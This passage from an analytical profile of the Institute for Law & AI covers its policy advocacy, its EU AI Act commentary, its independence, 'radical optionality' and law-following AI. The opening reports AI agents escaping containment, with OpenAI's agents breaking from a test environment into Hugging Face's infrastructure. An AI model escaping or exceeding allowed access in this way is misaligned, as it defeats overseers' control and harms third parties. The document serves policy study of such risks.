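By the summer of 2026, LawAI was arguing for new rules as well as analysing other people's. On 24 August it held an event in Washington with an AI policy centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) (LawAI, 2026). By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

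Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who had helped release the June draft bill, gave the keynote, and a policy manager from Hugging Face gave a technical presentation. On a panel with Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold said that companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient. Arnold wanted a legal duty to report incidents, powers to investigate the serious ones, more information about how companies use AI internally, and a prepared government response. In October LawAI published recommended amendments to California's incident reporting rules.

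In 2023 LawAI was wary of direct advocacy. Its position on incident reporting is still fairly close to its expertise, since the main questions are what a company must report and who may investigate. The event brought LawAI into contact with a member of Congress who was already working on AI legislation. Any effect on a bill would take longer to appear.

### Interpreting the EU AI Act

LawAI's EU team spends much of its time working out what the AI Act means. The Act, which has 113 articles and 13 annexes, came into force on 1 August 2024. Interpretation matters more for a law in force than for a bill, because companies have to act on the words as they stand, and regulators and courts decide which reading prevails. When LawAI found an ambiguity in the moratorium, by contrast, senators could still change the wording before they voted.

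A good argument for one reading of a law can change what a company has to do without any new legislation. Suppose a law requires developers to report serious incidents, and an AI agent escapes during an internal test. The developer must report the escape if the law covers testing, but not if it covers only products on the market.

Much of the detail is in guidance and standards that accompany the Act. The most important example for LawAI is the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Winter, LawAI's director, was a legal adviser to the European AI Office, which oversees those rules, while the office prepared the Code's chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code. LawAI calls Winter's role "unique" but does not say which passages the advice changed. The appointment is good evidence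 that LawAI had access to the regulator while the text could still change, but it does not show how the chapter would have read without Winter.

That month Winter also spoke to a European Parliament committee on protecting democracy. Winter recommended a stronger AI Office and law-following AI, LawAI's proposal that AI agents refuse actions that break a defined set of laws. According to Winter, the office's budget was smaller than the €190 million pay package that Meta had reportedly offered a single researcher. LawAI reports the invitation and the recommendations but no resulting change.

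In April 2026, LawAI and the University of Cambridge launched the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, which explains the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models provision by provision. About a dozen outside contributors write for it, and LawAI's staff edit it. Winter, the general editor, said that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Contributors therefore give the strongest arguments for each interpretation and say when they prefer one.

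The timing was good because the EU's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin later that year. The EU team has also worked on newer questions. LawAI's *Research* lists an August 2026 report on Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute, and October publications on biological risks and incident reporting under the Act. Citations of the *Commentary* by courts or regulators would be better evidence of influence than LawAI's own claims.

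### Outside opinion and independence

Official invitations offer some support for LawAI's account. In January 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, chose Arnold as one of 12 experts for a panel on AI and privacy. GAO made two recommendations to the White House budget office in March 2026. With 12 people on the panel, nobody can say how much Arnold contributed to the recommendations.

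Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends LawAI to donors. In *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, Founders Pledge praises the organisation's combination of research and practical advice, and says lawmakers need legal experts to write AI rules that are precise and can survive a court challenge. It adds that people LawAI trained have moved into influential positions, and that LawAI could use considerably more money to meet demand. These are sensible reasons, and the moratorium shows why careful drafting matters. But Founders Pledge gives no example of a law that LawAI improved, so its recommendation is mostly a judgment about the organisation's quality and potential.

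More money also raises questions about LawAI's independence. LawAI says it works with people across political lines and that a diverse group of donors helps keep it free of commercial and political influence. But it names no donors in the finance section of its 2025 annual report, and it doesn't name its consulting clients in industry or say whether they pay. The Legal Priorities Project got most of its early money from funders close to effective altruism, and the annual report doesn't show how far that has changed.

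LawAI's published work gives some reason for confidence in its independence. Heritage researchers found its analysis useful, and LawAI staff have publicly called for a better investigation of OpenAI's breach at Hugging Face. Still, a client can influence which questions a think tank studies without changing its answers, and only disclosure would let outsiders check for that.

The position in Europe is more delicate because Winter advised the AI Office on the Code, asked Parliament to strengthen the office, and now edits a commentary on the law it enforces. Each role is reasonable, and someone who worked on the Code will understand the rules better than most. But an interpretation that Winter favoured as an adviser could later appear in the *Commentary* as neutral scholarship. The policy of presenting both sides reduces this danger, though editors still decide which arguments are strongest.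 Readers could account for that more easily if each chapter disclosed which of its contributors and editors had advised the AI Office.

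## How does it prepare for legal problems that have not yet arrived?

Besides advising on bills, which can help only within weeks, LawAI does work that may not matter for years. It has a strategy for governments that don't yet know what they will need to regulate, develops legal rules for AI agents that could take over much of an official's work, and trains lawyers whom regulators may need later.

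### Radical optionality

A government that regulates AI early may misjudge the technology and lose some of its benefits, while one that waits may face a serious danger without the staff or legal powers to respond. To address both risks, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to regulate competently. Mackenzie Arnold presented the same idea in a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Bullock (2026) calls it a guiding philosophy for LawAI, which considers it when choosing research projects, bills to comment on and policies to push for.

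The argument has four premises. Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how society can best gain its benefits and limit its risks. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they need to start before the technology exists. Winter and Bullock do not defend the first premise, but Bullock thinks even a small chance of transformative AI is enough to support the argument.

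The first and last premises are in tension if progress is fast. A government that needs five years to build an expert agency gains little from starting now if transformative AI arrives in two. Simple reporting rules would still help, because an agency could start collecting information within months.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to commit "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital", a line that the newsletter Import AI quotes from their essay. The reasoning is based on expected value. A $1 billion programme with a one-in-twenty chance of helping breaks even if the help is worth $20 billion, which is small next to the value of an industrial revolution. But this calculation would justify almost any programme with some chance of helping, so governments cannot use it to decide which ones to fund first. Winter and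 Bullock worry about harm to innovation rather than the expense, and they chose their policies to keep that harm low.

Several of those policies would give governments more information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts about their models, so that academics and civil society can examine them. Reporting rules make companies send more sensitive details to a government agency, which can keep trade secrets confidential. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced models, covering safety test results and security measures, among other things. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once both kinds of rule exist, Winter and Bullock would add independent audits to check whether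 companies follow their own safety plans.

Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would also protect people who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. They argue that releasing a model like that to the public without warning would probably have been legal but could have done great harm.

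Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of the plan, because information is of little use to an agency with nobody to interpret it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that tests advanced models, has a budget of about $10 million according to LawAI, and its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the center a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call in during an emergency. In the EU, they would speed up hiring and resist pressure to divide posts among nationalities.

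They also want rules that officials can update, as LawAI had advised California. The state's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on another whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed a new statute to lower the threshold. Another option is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as when a model shows dangerous abilities in a test. Winter and Bullock opposed the 2025 moratorium on similar grounds, because it would have removed state rules before any federal ones existed.

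### The case against the market and strict precaution

Some libertarian writers want governments to enforce existing law and otherwise leave AI developers alone. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this view, because they think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused many deaths by leading countries to burn dirtier fuels. But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes as important to armies as those weapons are, the state will intervene anyway. If it hasn't prepared, it will probably intervene badly.

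They also argue that a self-regulating group of AI companies might write better safety standards than any agency could, but would have no legal power over a competitor that ignored those standards. Even the leading proposals for private regulators, by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, rely on a competent government office to license and supervise those regulators.

The strictest precautionary principle bars a developer from proceeding until it has proved its technology safe. Winter and Bullock reject this because regulation can also do harm, possibly more than the risk it is meant to prevent. They accept in theory that even a tiny chance of extinction could outweigh large ordinary benefits, but they don't think this settles the matter for AI, because research would continue in authoritarian states and advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

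They also doubt that governments can predict technology well enough to write detailed rules in advance. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In the podcast conversation *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) add that Europe's precautionary approach risks producing rules that regulators lack the expertise to enforce.

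Winter and Bullock fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They admit that it is almost as rough as the precautionary rule. It is least reliable for the worst risks, because no historical record could include a technology that wiped out humanity.

### Industry, political will and abuse of power

Critics can object that the plan suits AI companies and that governments may lack the will to carry it out. Both concerns came up in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*.

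The first concern has some basis, because Winter and Bullock deliberately picked measures that place little burden on companies. Some leading AI companies have asked for auditing requirements, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agreed with every recommendation in the essay. A company can accept a duty to report dangers much more easily than a duty to stop work.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures and keep campaigning for more. They also argue that companies answer to shareholders and therefore should not decide alone how to weigh AI's risks for everyone else. They want lawmakers to reform liability law to give developers a stronger financial reason to prevent harm. This is a good answer if light rules lead to stronger ones when needed, but not if legislators pass a transparency law and consider the job done.

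Winter and Bullock say their policies are at least more politically realistic than a ban on advanced AI or a halt to building data centres. California and New York have already passed transparency laws. But some evidence in the essay supports the critics. Almost everyone says they support more testing of AI models, yet a Senate bill to create a federal testing programme was never given a serious chance of passing.

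The harder problem is using the option in time, since Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. If-then rules could help, because legislators would agree on the trigger before a crisis. Legislators would still have to choose a trigger that regulators can detect early enough to act on.

Governments could also misuse the new powers. Winter and Bullock answer that collecting reports and testing models are weak powers, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies that hold them. They left out a large expansion of emergency powers because they take the danger of abuse seriously. Clark was less reassured and warned that a determined government can turn a modest power into a much more forceful one than its drafters imagined.

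The essay's own example supports Clark. Winter and Bullock describe how the US Department of War, in a contract dispute with Anthropic, appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company. As a further safeguard, they suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, with tests of how reliably each system refuses and a law against using those that fail.

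### Law-following AI

LawAI's Legal Frontiers team developed that safeguard. The team wants its proposals to make sense under many forecasts of AI progress. O'Keefe expects most of the team's impact to come from outside scholars, analysts and practitioners who refine the ideas and put them into practice. The approach assumes that lawmakers facing a new problem will turn to an answer somebody has already worked out.

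The team's choice of subjects has been timely in at least one case. In July 2025, LawAI published a list of topics for future research that included rules for how AI companies use their own models internally. About a year later, the containment failures discussed at LawAI's Washington event made the subject urgent. This shows that the team picked a real problem, but not that its work affected anyone's response to it.

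O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter set out the team's main idea in a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. According to LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the idea is that designers should make AI agents refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve. Courts can already punish some of the people who misuse an agent, but only after the harm that a refusal would have prevented.

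In a hypothetical case, a White House aide tells an AI agent at the tax agency to audit a list of the president's critics. US law forbids White House staff from asking tax officials to audit a particular person and requires officials who receive such a request to report it. A human official might refuse, warn a colleague or resign. An obedient agent would start hundreds of audits within minutes, while a law-following agent would decline and continue with its lawful work.

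Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, has warned that a president could gain far more personal control over the government if AI agents replace the people who carry out presidential orders. Presidents have always depended on large numbers of these people, who can slow down or refuse.

Winter recommended law-following AI to the European Parliament mainly on democratic grounds. Laws come from a public process, unlike the values that companies build into their models. When a legislature changes the law, agents designed to follow it can adjust their behaviour. They also will not blindly obey whoever gives them orders.

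The tax example also exposes a legal gap. The ban on requesting audits applies to the aide and the duty to report applies to employees of the agency, but neither applies to the AI agent. LawAI calls this the Law-Grounding Problem. The law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent told to follow the law has no legal duties to follow. LawAI proposes giving agents legal duties of their own without making them legal persons, which means that legislators would have to decide what those duties are.

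One difficulty is choosing which laws to include. If the list covers every law, an agent may refuse useful work over a trivial or outdated rule, and an agent working in several countries may have to break one country's law to obey another's. A short list, limited for example to serious crimes and basic constitutional rights, avoids much of this but leaves gaps. Agents will also lack important facts. Auditing a critic of the president is legal if the agency chose that person by its normal criteria, but the agent may not know how the person was chosen.

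Somebody also has to decide what the law means when lawyers disagree. If the agent defers to the government's lawyers, they can approve an illegal order. If it follows an interpretation built in by its developer, a private company gains something like a veto over the state. Courts have the best claim to decide, but agents will act thousands of times before a judge rules. Agents may also help officials draft and apply the laws they are supposed to obey, which would make the law a less independent check on them than it looks.

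Winter's democratic argument is much weaker in a dictatorship, where an agent that adjusts to every change in the law becomes a tool of persecution. The basic proposal partly answers this problem, because an agent that refuses illegal orders does not have to accept every legal one. A developer could also train it to refuse cruel orders, but that does not help when the law itself requires the cruelty, for example by making it a crime not to report dissidents.

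There are also ways to restrain an agent besides building in obedience to law. Henry Thompson, an economist and former LawAI fellow, built a simple model in which agents with dangerous goals still behave normally because they have limited budgets and face government sanctions. In that model, outside institutions can partly substitute for better design. How far this applies to real agents depends on whether governments can detect and punish what the agents do.

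So far, most signs that other scholars have taken up law-following AI come from LawAI's own events. In August 2025, it held a two-day workshop on the subject at Christ's College, Cambridge. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, left with ideas for papers and new collaborations, and LawAI planned a second workshop for June 2026. Published work by people with no connection to LawAI, including criticism of the idea, would be stronger evidence.

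The team extended the idea to international law in December 2025, when Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi published an article on AI agents that follow treaties. States often break their promises to each other, and a state could make its promises more credible by using agents that refuse to violate a treaty. Other states would need a way to check that it had not secretly replaced those agents with ones that would violate the treaty if ordered to.

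A newer project deals with automated governance, the use of AI to carry out legal and administrative work. One likely application is automated compliance, in which AI systems do the testing and paperwork that regulation requires. If this makes compliance much cheaper, some rules that are too burdensome today may become worth adopting.

### Fellowships, events and alumni

Regulators, companies and universities lack lawyers who understand AI. LawAI trains some, hoping they will take jobs there and make better decisions than the people who would otherwise have been hired. It also argues that a field should not depend on any single source of expertise, including LawAI.

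The main programme is a paid summer fellowship with separate tracks for US law, EU law and Legal Frontiers. Fellows work on a research project with a mentor, get help with career planning, and can spend a week in Washington or Cambridge hearing from experts. LawAI has also added a winter fellowship.

LawAI says applications for its seasonal fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, or 9.5 times as many. That comparison seems to count two programmes in 2025 but only one in 2024. LawAI reports a 6.8-fold increase for the summer programme, which received 4,971 applications in 2025, and this matches its other figures only if all 638 applications in 2024 were for that programme. Summer applications were then about 7.8 times the 2024 number, not 9.5. The 2024 total was also a low starting point, down from 864 applicants in 2023.

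This is still a very large increase in demand. Many more lawyers and students wanted to work on AI by 2025, and AI tools have probably made applications easier to write. Any effect on policy has to come from the people LawAI accepts, and LawAI does not report the number of places alongside the number of applications. The increase does give LawAI many more narrowly rejected applicants for the comparison that the Legal Priorities Project lacked the staff to make in 2022.

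The Institute for Law & AI's three main events in 2025 drew more than 200 participants and more than 50 experts and moderators. They were the workshop on law-following AI, a four-day forum in Cambridge on European AI law, and a five-day Summer Institute in Airlie, Virginia, where speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

In 2022, much of the Summer Institute's task was to interest newcomers in longtermism. By 2025, participants were discussing liability, insurance and export controls. People can find these subjects important without accepting any view about the distant future, so LawAI can recruit from a much larger group. Its alumni may therefore share its technical knowledge but not its original reasons for working on AI.

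Some fellows say the programme changed the direction of their careers. Julius Hattingh, a 2025 fellow, was "quite confident" that it had done so, and LawAI lists an article by Hattingh on trade secrets and AI transparency rules among its 2025 publications. LawAI's annual report profiles three former fellows. Two now work at LawAI, and the third, Thompson, is an assistant professor at the University of Mississippi.

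The best evidence of impact comes from the European AI Office, which two former LawAI research scholars joined in 2025. By the time of the annual report, two more had accepted offers for 2026, and a former summer fellow was due to start that year. LawAI considers the office badly short of resources, so five trained lawyers could make a real difference. But four of the five had been research scholars, who are LawAI staff, so their moves are better evidence of whom LawAI hires than of what its summer fellowship achieves. The office will also have several people who learned the AI Act at the same institute, which could make it less likely to question LawAI's interpretations.
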